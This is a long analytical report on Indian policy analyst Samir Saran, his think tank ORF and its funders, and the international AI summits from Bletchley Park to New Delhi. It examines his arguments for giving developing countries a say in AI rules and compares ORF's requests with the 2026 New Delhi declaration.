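# Samir Saran on the Global South, frontier AI governance and the AI summits

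## Who Samir Saran is and how the AI summits developed

Samir Saran is an Indian policy analyst and the president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He works on technology, climate and energy policy, and India's place in the world. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary who also writes on AI and geopolitics, is a different person. Samir Saran argues that a handful of rich countries should not write the rules for the most advanced AI systems on their own, and that the rules should help poorer countries develop as well as limit harm. The context for his position is a series of international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

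Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build, most of them in the United States and China. Those companies need compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run the models. AI governance covers the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The Global South is a loose political name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Their interests often differ. India has a large technology industry and is building its own language models, while many other countries will mostly import AI. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. India has such systems for its 1.4 billion people, and its government offers its experience with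 them to other developing countries.

### Saran's career and writing

Saran trained as an electrical engineer at the Manipal Institute of Technology, took a master's degree in media studies at the London School of Economics and wrote his doctorate at the Global Sustainability Institute in the UK, according to *Samir Saran*, a profile on the site of ORF's affiliate ORF Middle East. Wikipedia's *Samir Saran* lists earlier jobs in power, retail, petrochemicals, telecoms and media at Reliance Industries, one of India's largest conglomerates. Reliance is ORF's largest donor.

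Much of his public work is bringing people together. He curates the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly geopolitics conference in New Delhi that draws foreign ministers and heads of government, and he founded CyFy, a yearly conference on cybersecurity and internet governance. He is also founder and president of the Raisina Policy Institute Foundation, the separate body that organises the Dialogue, according to the World Economic Forum's *Samir Saran*. He chairs the Forum's council on geopolitics and has served on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. He also sits on the board of ORF America and is president of ORF Middle East.

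He was writing about technology and world order before the summits began. On 23 May 2023, five months before Bletchley, he and the Spanish academic Manuel Muñiz published the essay "AI, Democracy, and the Global Order". Its one-line summary in Project Syndicate's *Samir Saran* is that appropriate regulation of AI requires several international agreements, not one. Three of his five books cover related subjects. He wrote *Pax Sinica*, on China, with Akhil Deo, *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative* with the politician Shashi Tharoor, and *GeoTechnoGraphy*, on power and identity in the digital age, with Anirban Sarma. A good deal of his longer work on these questions is co-written, so the views in it may not be his alone.

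### ORF's money and its ties to the Indian government

The family of Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance, helped to set up ORF in September 1990. *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), a critical article in the Indian magazine *The Caravan*, discusses the think tank in the context of the family's earlier ventures in the press. In 1986 the *Indian Express* had accused Reliance of manipulating its share price and evading duties, and Ambani wanted a newspaper that could answer it. His son-in-law bought a struggling weekly, which reappeared in December 1989 as the *Observer of Business and Politics*. The article also quotes an interview in which Ambani attributed his success to how he handled the government: "You have to sell your ideas to the Government." The remark is weak evidence about how ORF behaves now, because he was talking about Reliance some years before ORF existed, but it is a reason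 to find out how much Reliance contributes to ORF.

An often-repeated estimate from 2015 put Reliance's share of ORF's budget at about 65 percent, down from 95 percent until 2009. The quarterly entries in the Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received* add up to about 370 million rupees from Indian donors in the year to March 2025. Reliance gave 225 million of that (roughly $2.7 million), or 61 percent. Entries in the Observer Research Foundation's *Foreign contributions received* add another 185 million rupees for the same twelve months, which brings Reliance's share of all donations down to about 41 percent. Neither percentage is strictly comparable with the 2015 estimate, since a budget can include income other than donations.

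The percentage also understates Reliance's importance in one respect. ORF labels Reliance's money "core funding and general grant", while every other domestic donor that year paid for particular projects. Core money keeps a think tank itself running, whereas a think tank that loses a project donor can drop the project.

The largest donors after Reliance were Aramco Asia India, an arm of the Saudi state oil company, which gave about 85 million rupees, and the Gates Foundation, which gave 42 million. India's Ministry of External Affairs gave 15.5 million, under 3 percent of the total and less than the US State Department, which gave about 22 million. Google, Microsoft and Facebook's Indian company, all part of groups with a direct interest in AI rules, together gave about 17 million. Foreign contributions have since grown to about 295 million rupees in the year to March 2026, nearly two-thirds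 of it from the Gates Foundation. Some of the foreign money funds work on AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* lists a $50,000 grant in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

So the Indian government is a minor funder of ORF, and its closer tie is through shared events. ORF holds the Raisina Dialogue with the Ministry of External Affairs. According to news items in ThePrint's *Observer Research Foundation*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi has inaugurated the Dialogue and the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has spoken there. In September 2025, ORF, the Reliance Foundation and the UN in India ran "India Day" events in New York during the UN General Assembly. Jaishankar spoke at those too, according to Reliance Foundation's *‘India Day’ events in UNGA week, spotlight innovations for the Global South* (2025). Jaishankar's son, Dhruva Jaishankar,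 heads ORF America.

Saran is not a detached observer of summits hosted by the Indian government. His organisation runs its best-known event with a ministry of that government and needs ministers to keep attending. Its largest donor has a telecoms business that stands to gain if India spends heavily on networks and data centres. His praise for an Indian summit therefore needs more support from other sources than his criticism of one would. These ties are not evidence that a donor or a minister tells him what to write, and his organisation's funders, which include the American and British governments, do not all share the same interests. His case about who should write the rules depends much less on who he is, and readers can judge it on its merits.

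### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government opened the series with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a paper from the New Delhi defence and security think tank MP-IDSA, attributes the summit to worries about misuse and loss of control. Misuse could include using an AI system to help develop a chemical or biological weapon, while loss of control means that developers can no longer direct or stop an advanced system. The meeting was small and invitation-only, and Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* describes it as an attempt by a few governments and frontier laboratories to find a shared vocabulary for risk.

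Its main document, the Bletchley Declaration, set out a common view of the risks and opportunities of frontier AI and called for more cooperation on safety. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) records that 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed it, along with the European Union. Companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to do the testing. India called for a shared understanding of frontier risks and promoted what AI could do for public services, a theme that became more important when India hosted the summit.

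South Korea and Britain held the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, with many participants joining by video. President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired it. (After leaving office, Sunak spoke at a joint Carnegie and ORF event on AI in New Delhi. Singh and colleagues work at Carnegie's Indian centre.) The summit was meant to continue the safety work from Bletchley, with innovation and inclusion added to the agenda. MP-IDSA reports the view that these additions diluted the focus on risk. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include voluntary promises to publish frameworks for identifying intolerable risks and to halt development if necessary.

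The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, had far fewer signatories than the Bletchley Declaration. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU endorsed it. India, China, Brazil and South Africa did not. This is probably the best evidence from the summits for the view that rich countries write the rules for AI, although the declaration covered only participants in the leaders' session, so the gaps may reflect the guest list rather than refusals to sign. India did join a separate ministerial statement, in which 27 states agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

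President Emmanuel Macron and Modi co-chaired France's meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It came at the end of a week of scientific and cultural events and drew representatives of more than 100 countries. France widened the agenda to include the public interest, sustainability, access to infrastructure and the economic opportunities in AI. In his opening address, as summarised by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025), Modi said that governance was about promoting innovation and using it for the global good, as well as managing risks. He asked for access to AI for all, especially the Global South, said India was ready to share its experience with digital public infrastructure, and announced that India would host the next summit.

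The main document in Paris was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Singh and colleagues list 58 countries as supporters in their table of the summits, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, though they give the number of states as 57 in their text. The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little about national security. The US government gave no official reason, but Vice President J.D. Vance had warned in his speech that too much regulation would hold back innovation. India had now helped to chair a summit with a much broader membership than Seoul's, but the statement lacked the support of the United States, where several of the leading frontier companies are based.

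India then hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi over five days in February 2026, with the main meeting planned for 19 and 20 February. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the Global South. Its stated purpose was to shift the focus from building frontier models safely to using AI in farming, health care, education and government for people whom existing technology has served badly. The organisers arranged the programme under three headings (people, planet and progress), with seven working groups. The main document was a leaders' declaration that 92 countries endorsed, this time including the United States and Britain.

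Attendance figures differ by more than a factor of two. While the event was under way, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reported that Indian officials expected 250,000 people. Fathom, an American non-profit whose staff were there, gives more than 250,000 registered attendees over the five days. In April, Singh and colleagues put the number at approximately 600,000 in-person attendees. Fathom's figure is safer to quote because it clearly counts people who registered, though some may not have attended. Singh and colleagues do not explain how the higher figure was calculated. It might count entries at the gate, which would count someone who came on three days three times.

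Both numbers also cover a large exhibition with over 300 exhibitors, so neither can be fairly compared with the short guest list at Bletchley. Diplomatic turnout is easier to compare. Twenty-two heads of state or government came to New Delhi, along with delegations from more than 100 countries, about as many countries as in Paris a year before. Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

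## Saran's argument about who writes the rules and what they are for

Saran set out much of his position before the first summit, in his May 2023 essay with Manuel Muñiz, the provost of IE University in Spain. The essay is about what governments should agree on with each other. His next long text on the subject, "Moving Horizons", is about how a country can regulate AI built mostly by foreign companies. He wrote the paper with two co-authors, and ORF published it in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit.

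### The 2023 essay on international agreements

In *AI, democracy and the global order*, Muñiz and Saran (2023) begin with March 2023, when companies released GPT-4, Claude and several other AI tools within two weeks. They expect AI to bring education and health care to millions of people whom existing services neglect, and to speed up research. They also expect it to spread fake news, put people out of work on a large scale and perhaps produce tools that threaten human existence. They write that many people believe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can teach itself any mental task humans can do, will pose such a threat.

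Muñiz and Saran want several agreements because AI affects several areas of policy. It changes which countries have military power, concentrates economic gains in some regions and companies, and affects people's rights and beliefs. An agreement on weapons would not address how countries tax digital companies. They compare AI with climate change, which governments used to leave to scientists and technical experts and now treat as part of foreign policy. They think diplomats still make that earlier mistake with technology by leaving it to energy, finance or defence ministries.

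They want UN agreements to limit the use of some technologies in war, beginning with a treaty that bans lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Other agreements would regulate cyberspace, especially attacks by autonomous bots. New trade rules would restrict exports of technology that helps governments suppress dissent or greatly strengthen their armed forces. They also want fairer competition in the digital economy, partly through tax. On rights, they support UNESCO's work on a global framework for AI ethics and propose a global Charter of Digital Rights. They want democracies to develop a common approach to regulating AI, because states and companies could combine AI with mass surveillance to manipulate and repress people.

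None of these agreements would cover the training or release of the most capable models, even though AGI is the gravest danger Muñiz and Saran raise. Their climate comparison also supports a different plan, because climate diplomacy has a central treaty, the 1992 UN framework convention, and later agreements build on it. They propose no central treaty for AI, so it is unclear who would deal with a risk that none of their agreements covered.

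Their case for wider participation is mainly a case for India, and they never use the term Global South. They expect India to have the world's third-largest economy by about 2028, and they argue that its decisions on AI will determine how billions of people use the technology. They conclude that American and European technology diplomacy could fail without India, and that it must accommodate India's culture and economic interests to succeed. Because this argument rests on India's influence, it gives Western governments a reason to listen to India but much less reason to listen to Malawi or Laos. Their call for a common approach among democracies also fits poorly with a claim on behalf of all developing countries, since many are not democracies.

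### The "Moving Horizons" framework

"Moving Horizons" grew out of Saran's keynote speech at a symposium on AI policy at Stanford University on 16 April 2024. The programme in Stanford HAI's *AI+Policy Symposium* (2024) lists the directors of the American and Japanese AI safety institutes on the next panel, so the testing of frontier models was a main topic of the event.

In *Moving Horizons*, Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) write about developing countries in general and argue mainly that they are treated unfairly. The United States and China build most of the technology. The EU writes the most ambitious rules for it, which also apply to companies outside the EU. Developing countries supply data and collect little of the revenue, and they may have to follow EU rules that make it harder to compete. Companies discuss regulation with Brussels and a few other capitals and ignore the rest. New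 companies in poorer countries also often have to rent compute from the large technology companies they hope to compete with.

The authors are just as critical of the usual international response, which is to publish non-binding ethical principles. These can conflict in practice; protecting privacy, for example, can make it harder to collect data that represents everyone. The authors also criticise the Council of Europe's AI treaty of May 2024, the first binding one, for being vague about obligations and not settling who is liable for harm. They do not discuss the summits, but their objection to non-binding principles also applies to the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations.

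Their alternative combines two approaches. Under responsive regulation, a regulator usually starts with support and persuasion and turns to harsher measures if a company does not cooperate. Risk-based regulation increases a company's duties with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Under their proposal, regulators would anticipate, recognise, assess and manage risks, and keep adjusting as AI changes.

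To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose an Indian company builds a triage tool on an American AI model and sells it to public hospitals, where it ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor.

To **anticipate and recognise risks**, regulators identify the problem, work out whom it is likely to affect and decide which government department should deal with it. They also need staff who can spot changes in the technology and reorganise in response. The health ministry would probably take the lead on the triage tool. It would have to know which hospitals were using the tool before patients came to harm, perhaps by making hospitals register it. It would consult nurses and patients as well as the Indian company and the American developer.

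**Assessing risks.** Regulators classify each risk by its severity, causes and effects, and decide who is responsible for what. The triage tool might rank women with heart attacks too low because the model learned mostly from men's symptoms, or it might misread a patient who describes her pain in Tamil. The fault could lie in the American model, in the Indian company's changes to it, or with a nurse who trusted the ranking too much. Saran and colleagues want regulators to divide up responsibility at this stage because they worry that companies will otherwise deny it. But they give no rule for dividing it, and they accept that cause and fault are hard to trace in systems that are opaque and keep learning.

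**Managing risks through standards and support.** Governments, companies, users and academics agree on standards and revise them with experience. A standard for triage tools might require companies to report error rates by sex and language, and the government could help by supplying anonymised patient records for testing. The authors also recommend the three stages they say Covid-19 vaccines went through: a controlled trial, a trial across a large population, and only then commercial use. The company might first test its tool on past cases, then in a group of hospitals where nurses still made every decision. Regular audits, like financial audits, would follow.

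**Managing risks through escalation.** If a company does not fix a problem, an industry or professional body steps in, then a government regulator, and finally the authorities can shut the system down. The starting point depends on how serious the risk is, so a tool that could kill patients might go straight to the government regulator. The proposal sets no thresholds for moving from one stage to the next. A larger difficulty is that India could remove the triage tool from its hospitals but could not easily make the American developer fix or withdraw the underlying model. A small country would have even less influence, because the developer would lose little by leaving its market.

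Shared standards could make up for some of that weakness. Saran and colleagues want each country to build its own regulators, expertise and AI industry, and to bring its national aims into the writing of international standards from the start. They note that many governments borrow principles from the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and that these principles may not suit every society. In the triage example, an international standard might require tests on the kinds of patients who will use the tool, while each country could choose the languages and the acceptable error rate. A developer that faced the same basic requirement in fifty countries would have a much stronger reason to meet it. Saran and colleagues do not name a body to write such standards or explain what should happen when national aims conflict.

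They say very little about severe risks from frontier AI. They do not discuss a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developers can no longer control. They come closest in a passage on military AI, where they describe growing investment in autonomous weapons and ask whether civil and military uses need different rules. They also accept that some risk can remain even after a company has put strong controls in place. Most of the harms they describe, such as discriminatory hiring software and facial recognition that works less well on darker skin, were already happening in 2024.

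Their procedure is also poorly suited to dangers that arise while a company is still training a model, when a regulator in an importing country has nothing to examine. The voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul a month earlier did cover that stage, including a promise to halt development if necessary. The 2024 paper does not mention the existential threat that Saran and Muñiz raised in 2023. Perhaps Saran's priorities had changed, or his new co-authors had different ones.

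### Saran's remarks on the four summits

Searches of Saran's articles, interviews and speeches found no remark by him on the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi. The searches were not exhaustive, and he may well have talked about the summits at conferences or on television. ORF Middle East's profile lists twenty of his commentaries, including pieces on two UN climate summits and India's G20 presidency, but none has an AI summit in its title.

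He was active on technology policy around the time of each of the first three summits. In January 2024, between Bletchley Park and Seoul, ORF published an essay on governing technology that he wrote with Flavia Alves and Vera Songwe. "Moving Horizons" cites it in arguing for more attention to how fast companies deploy AI. He gave his Stanford speech five weeks before Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment's programme for the Global Technology Summit (2025) lists him as a speaker on a panel about technology partnerships between countries on 11 April 2025, two months after Paris, but does not record what he said. His book *GeoTechnoGraphy* came out the same year. *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, describes the book as mainly about the rise of the big technology companies and its consequences.

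Saran's ORF colleagues wrote about the New Delhi summit and held events before it (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026, *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*), but their views are not evidence of his. Any account of what Saran thinks about a particular summit is therefore an inference from his general argument.

### The argument as premises and conclusion

Put together, the essay and the paper support an argument of roughly this form:

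1. A few countries, and the large companies in them, write most of the rules for advanced AI.
2. AI and the rules for it affect people in many other countries.
3. People should have a say in rules that affect them.
4. Many of the countries without a say need AI for their development, as well as protection from its harms.
5. So those countries should help to write the rules, and the rules should support development as well as limit risk.

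Neither text lays the argument out in this way, and neither defends the third premise. Most people would accept some form of it, but it leaves open how much of a say is enough, which could be a veto, a vote or a chance to comment on a draft. A government that signs a summit declaration may have had almost no part in writing it. Giving a government a seat also doesn't necessarily give its citizens a say, particularly where the government uses AI to watch them.

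Saran and his co-authors have two other reasons for wider participation, neither of which depends on fairness. One is the 2023 essay's argument from influence, which works for India and a few other large countries, and the other is local knowledge. Officials in Brussels or Washington are unlikely to think of testing a triage tool on patients who speak Tamil, so rules they write alone will probably miss some harms. This is the strongest version of the case because it covers small countries as well as large ones, and because even a government that only wants the rules to work has reason to accept it.

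The move from the fourth premise to the conclusion is weaker. Developing countries may need AI, but it does not follow that the same agreements should both provide it and make it safe. For instance, governments could pay for compute and training through development banks and negotiate about dangerous models elsewhere. The 2023 essay supports this objection, since Muñiz and Saran wanted separate agreements for separate problems.

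### How many countries take part

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body checked which countries had joined a sample of seven major AI initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none of them, and seven countries were parties to all of them. The second figure is not very informative, because the sample included a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven.

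The figure of 118 is more informative, and it shows that most developing countries were absent from these initiatives. But the sample left out the UN's work, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted, so it was bound to show narrower participation than a full list would. The sample also included the Bletchley Declaration and the ministerial statement from Seoul. India, Saran's own country, signed both, so it is not one of the 118 and is a poor example of the exclusion he objects to.

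An older count is less lopsided. The Carnegie Endowment cites a 2020 survey of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58 percent of which came from Europe and North America. Those regions were over-represented, since they have less than a fifth of the world's people, but about two-fifths of the initiatives came from elsewhere. The percentage counts a small project the same as a major law.

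I found no newer count that uses the UN body's method, but a rough update is possible because 92 countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration. If that declaration were added to the sample, at most about 101 of the UN's 193 members would have no part in any of the initiatives, down from 118. The UN has also set up its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima (2026) spoke for an international network of internet rights groups at the governments' high-level segment.

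The first premise is therefore less true than it was in 2023 as a claim about who takes part in international discussions, but it has held up better as a claim about power. Signing a declaration gives a country no authority over the companies that build frontier AI. The United States and China have that authority because most of those companies are based there, and the EU has some because the companies want to sell in its market.

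*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the General Assembly in September 2026, where governments outside the West and China asked for a greater role in shaping the rules and better access to AI. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. South Korea, which had hosted one of the AI summits, proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the technology's basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that slowing down must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". A seat at the next summit would not address Pakistan's worry that safety rules could keep poorer countries from getting the technology at all.

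## What ORF sought from the New Delhi summit and what the summit delivered

ORF held 22 events between August 2025 and January 2026 to prepare for the New Delhi summit. Yadav and colleagues, who did not include Saran, summarised them in a report published in the month of the summit. They expected the discussions to contribute to the leaders' declaration, so it is fair to compare what participants asked for with what the summit delivered.

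### The 22 events

Eight of the events took place in India, four in Africa, four in Europe, three in the United States and three in the Gulf. ORF held none in Latin America or in Asia east of India. The African events were all in Egypt and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies. People from poorer countries may have attended, but the venues covered little of the Global South.

Indian officials were involved in several of the events. ORF ran two with the Ministry of External Affairs, one with the Indian embassy in Paris and one with India's mission to the UN in Geneva. ORF's *Secure Frontiers, Shared Futures* (2026) describes the last event, in Abu Dhabi, as an "official pre-summit dialogue". The series was therefore partly the host government's preparation for the summit, so the results were likely from the start to match some of ORF's requests.

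The subjects ranged from women's health and classroom tools to cyberattacks and data centres' water use. Yadav and colleagues credit proposals to events rather than named people, and often report a consensus without saying who disagreed.

### What the participants proposed

A roundtable in Cairo in November 2025 proposed a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund to keep rich countries and established companies from monopolising compute and the large models that others adapt. Yadav and colleagues give no size, donors or rules for either fund. Presumably a university in Dakar that wanted a speech model for Wolof could apply to one fund for time on AI chips and to the other for the cost of recording speakers. Neither fund is among the report's seven recommendations, which suggests that ORF's authors had stopped pressing for them before the summit opened.

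The most detailed case for building AI on digital public infrastructure came from an event in Dubai. Identity and payment systems produce structured records about millions of people, which AI models need. For example, if a farmer proves who she is with a digital identity and agrees to share her payment history, a small local company could use a model to estimate whether she can repay a loan, without first buying data from a bank or a large platform. AI can also improve these systems, for example by detecting payment fraud. The plan depends on real consent, because a government could use the same linked records to watch the farmer. It also doesn't help a country that hasn't built the identity system.

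**Local data protection.** Yadav and colleagues want each country to state in law what consent a company needs before it trains a model on personal data. They also want investment in secure local data storage. They complain, as "Moving Horizons" does, that poorer countries earn little from the data they supply. A consent law would protect privacy, but it would bring in revenue only if companies needed a country's data enough to pay for it.

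Yadav and colleagues propose coalitions of middle powers, in which India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa would join other developing countries to write standards, build AI together and secure supplies of hardware. The United States controls the most advanced computing and China controls many critical minerals, so either could hold back AI development elsewhere. "Moving Horizons" called for shared standards but named no body to write them, and a coalition could fill that role. Yadav and colleagues leave the membership and voting rules open. Participants in Johannesburg had a more definite model in mind, an AI Transparency Forum based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

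### The Menlo Park roundtable

On 16 December 2025, Carnegie India, ORF and ORF America held a closed-door meeting in Menlo Park, California, to advise on India's approach to the summit. ORF America's *The Need for New Deals* lists Saran as one of four speakers, along with Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and Amlan Mohanty, a Carnegie fellow. The summary gives the group's conclusions without recording who argued for what, so none of them can safely be attributed to Saran.

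The group's most distinctive concern was model assurance, meaning a guarantee that a country will keep its access to an AI model despite political disputes. The hospital triage tool in the earlier example depends on such access because it sends the symptoms a nurse enters to an American company's servers. If the US government restricted exports of AI services to India, or the company withdrew, the tool would stop working in every hospital on the same day.

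The group suggested keeping copies of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) inside the country and running more AI on local devices. With the weights in Chennai, the triage tool would keep working after a cut-off, though it would get no updates and would still need chips. This is harder to do with the best proprietary models, because their developers don't release the weights. Participants worried that open models were falling further behind the proprietary ones, which would leave poorer countries building on weaker technology. A promise from the developer would be of limited help, since its own government could overrule it.

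On regulation, the group preferred specific uses of AI in areas such as health and child safety to "abstract governance frameworks or premature regulation". This seems to conflict with "Moving Horizons", in which Saran and his co-authors wanted regulators to anticipate harm. The two positions are compatible if "premature" means written before anyone knows how people will use a system, but the summary doesn't define the word.

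Participants also wanted India to build data centres before semiconductor factories, and to pick a few priorities for the summit instead of covering everything.

### What the declaration says

The final declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. The Embassy of India in Belgrade has posted the text on its site as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Its seven parts, one for each of the summit's working groups, cover access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and efficiency.

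Nothing in it is binding. The signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. They promise no money, set no deadlines and appoint nobody to check on progress. One of these initiatives, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, is meant to widen access to compute, datasets and models. The charter is also voluntary, and according to Singh and colleagues only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it.

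The declaration's wording barely changed during the summit week. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU delegations received on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, and the final text differs from it only in small grammatical corrections. ORF's events were over by then, so they could have influenced earlier drafts.

Thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages and cultural settings. These promises are also voluntary, but a reader can at least check in a year or two whether a company has published anything.

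### Who signed it

Published totals of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration range from 86 to 92, mostly because countries kept joining and some counts include international organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). In March the Indian government told parliament that 92 "countries and international organisations" had endorsed the declaration, according to KNN India's *India Working With Global Partners For Inclusive Use Of AI* (2026).

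The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The common figure of 92 countries wrongly includes both, so the final count is most likely 90. On that count, up to about 103 UN members, rather than 101, would still be outside all the major AI initiatives in the UN advisory body's sample.

The embassy's list, which has all but three of the final signatories, includes the United States, China, Russia and all 27 members of the EU, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. European governments signed at a far higher rate than African ones, even though this was the first summit held in the Global South. South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Malawi and Laos are missing from the list. The African Union Commission had supported the Paris statement a year earlier but did not sign this one. A government may be missing only because it sent nobody or was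 slow with the paperwork.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry uses a standard format to cover the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed, so officials elsewhere can compare projects and judge whether one would work in their own country. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, which is used in Indian courtrooms. According to its entry, the system needs modest resources and suits courts with a common-law tradition, which many African countries share. Teams are already piloting it in Africa, though Singh and colleagues do not credit the Commons with starting the pilots.

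There is little public evidence of what the Commons has done since February. In March an Indian official and a manager from the government's AI programme presented it on a government webcast as a "dynamic repository", according to NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In April, Singh and colleagues warned that it would become an unreliable archive without permanent staff, stable funding and constant updating. They also suggested adding failed projects, since officials cannot learn which ideas to avoid from successes alone. Their employer, Carnegie India, helped to create the Commons, so their warning is more persuasive than their praise. A brief news search found no later account of its work and no case of a country adopting a project because of it.

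### Which requests survived

| Request | Result in New Delhi | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing proven uses of AI between developing countries | The Global AI Impact Commons | Adopted |
| No premature regulation (Menlo Park) | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and no new rules | Adopted |
| Multilingual AI Fund | A promise by companies to test models in more languages, with no fund | Diluted |
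| Skills training | Voluntary principles and a playbook | Diluted |
| Planning AI together with energy and water | Voluntary principles on efficient AI | Diluted |
| Global AI Infrastructure Fund | A voluntary charter on access, with no money | Dropped |
| AI built on DPI | A general line about digital infrastructure | Dropped from the text |
| Local data protection | No mention of privacy or consent | Dropped |
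| Coalitions of middle powers | A general call for cooperation | Dropped |
| Model assurance (Menlo Park) | No guarantee of access | Dropped |
| A few clear priorities (Menlo Park) | Seven themes | Ignored |

The requests that survived required little of governments. An infrastructure fund needs donors, and model assurance would require the United States to give up some control over its companies' exports. The American delegation said at the summit that it strongly opposed any mechanism for global governance of AI, so the United States probably wouldn't have signed an agreement that constrained it. The summit's agenda was already being discussed at the first ORF event, in August 2025, so the adoption of a request doesn't mean that ORF caused it.

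The idea of a fund came up again in New Delhi, where UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The fund was still only a proposal in May. The same paper cites building costs of $5–6 million per megawatt for the cheaper data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. At that price, the whole fund would pay for at most 600 megawatts, about two-fifths of what India alone had in 2025, with nothing left for chips, electricity or training.

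### Did hosting give developing countries more say?

South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published the most favourable assessment of the summit, though its two authors write in their own names. They argue that the summit put the needs of poorer countries at the centre of the discussion and let their representatives speak to world leaders. Their best evidence is that many delegates from developing countries took part in the UN's consultation on its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held alongside the summit, because they were already in New Delhi. Travel and visas make that harder in Geneva or New York. The authors also want the summit to lead to more than "symbolism".

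ORF America's assessment is warmer towards India and more cautious about the results. Bean, in *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, describes India as a bridge between the countries that make advanced technology and those where it could do most good, but thinks its success "remains uncertain" because poor infrastructure and connectivity put investors off. He praises India's shared pool of 38,000 AI chips, which users can rent cheaply, and reports plans for 20,000 more. The pool addresses the shortage of compute inside India, but Bean mentions no arrangement for a company in Nairobi to use it.

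In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue that countries in the Global South still offer their resources, land and populations to help others scale up AI. They find this especially stark in the Pax Silica Declaration, the basis of an alliance organised by the United States. ORF's participants had made a similar complaint about data, and the summit's declaration did nothing to address it.

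A further objection is that India's interests differ from those of the Global South as a whole. Yadav and colleagues advise India to test AI on its own huge population and export what works to other developing countries, which would make India a seller and many of its partners customers. A health ministry in Zambia would want low prices, control of its patients' data and the freedom to change supplier, whether the supplier was Indian or American. It might still gain, because an Indian alternative would give it more bargaining power with American and Chinese companies. But it would have to negotiate with India too, so it could not rely on India to represent its interests.

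The money announced around the summit also went mainly to India. Singh and colleagues report pledges of $110 billion from Reliance, ORF's largest donor, and $100 billion from the Adani group, another Indian conglomerate, both spread over several years. The advice from Menlo Park to put data centres first suited such companies, although it also has an obvious rationale in a country with about 3 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. The burdens will also fall on India, since many of its data centres are in cities already short of water.

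In July 2026 India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the UN Dialogue in Geneva that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). India is much closer to meeting that condition than most of the countries it hopes to represent, and the poorest of them would have to wait longest for a say.

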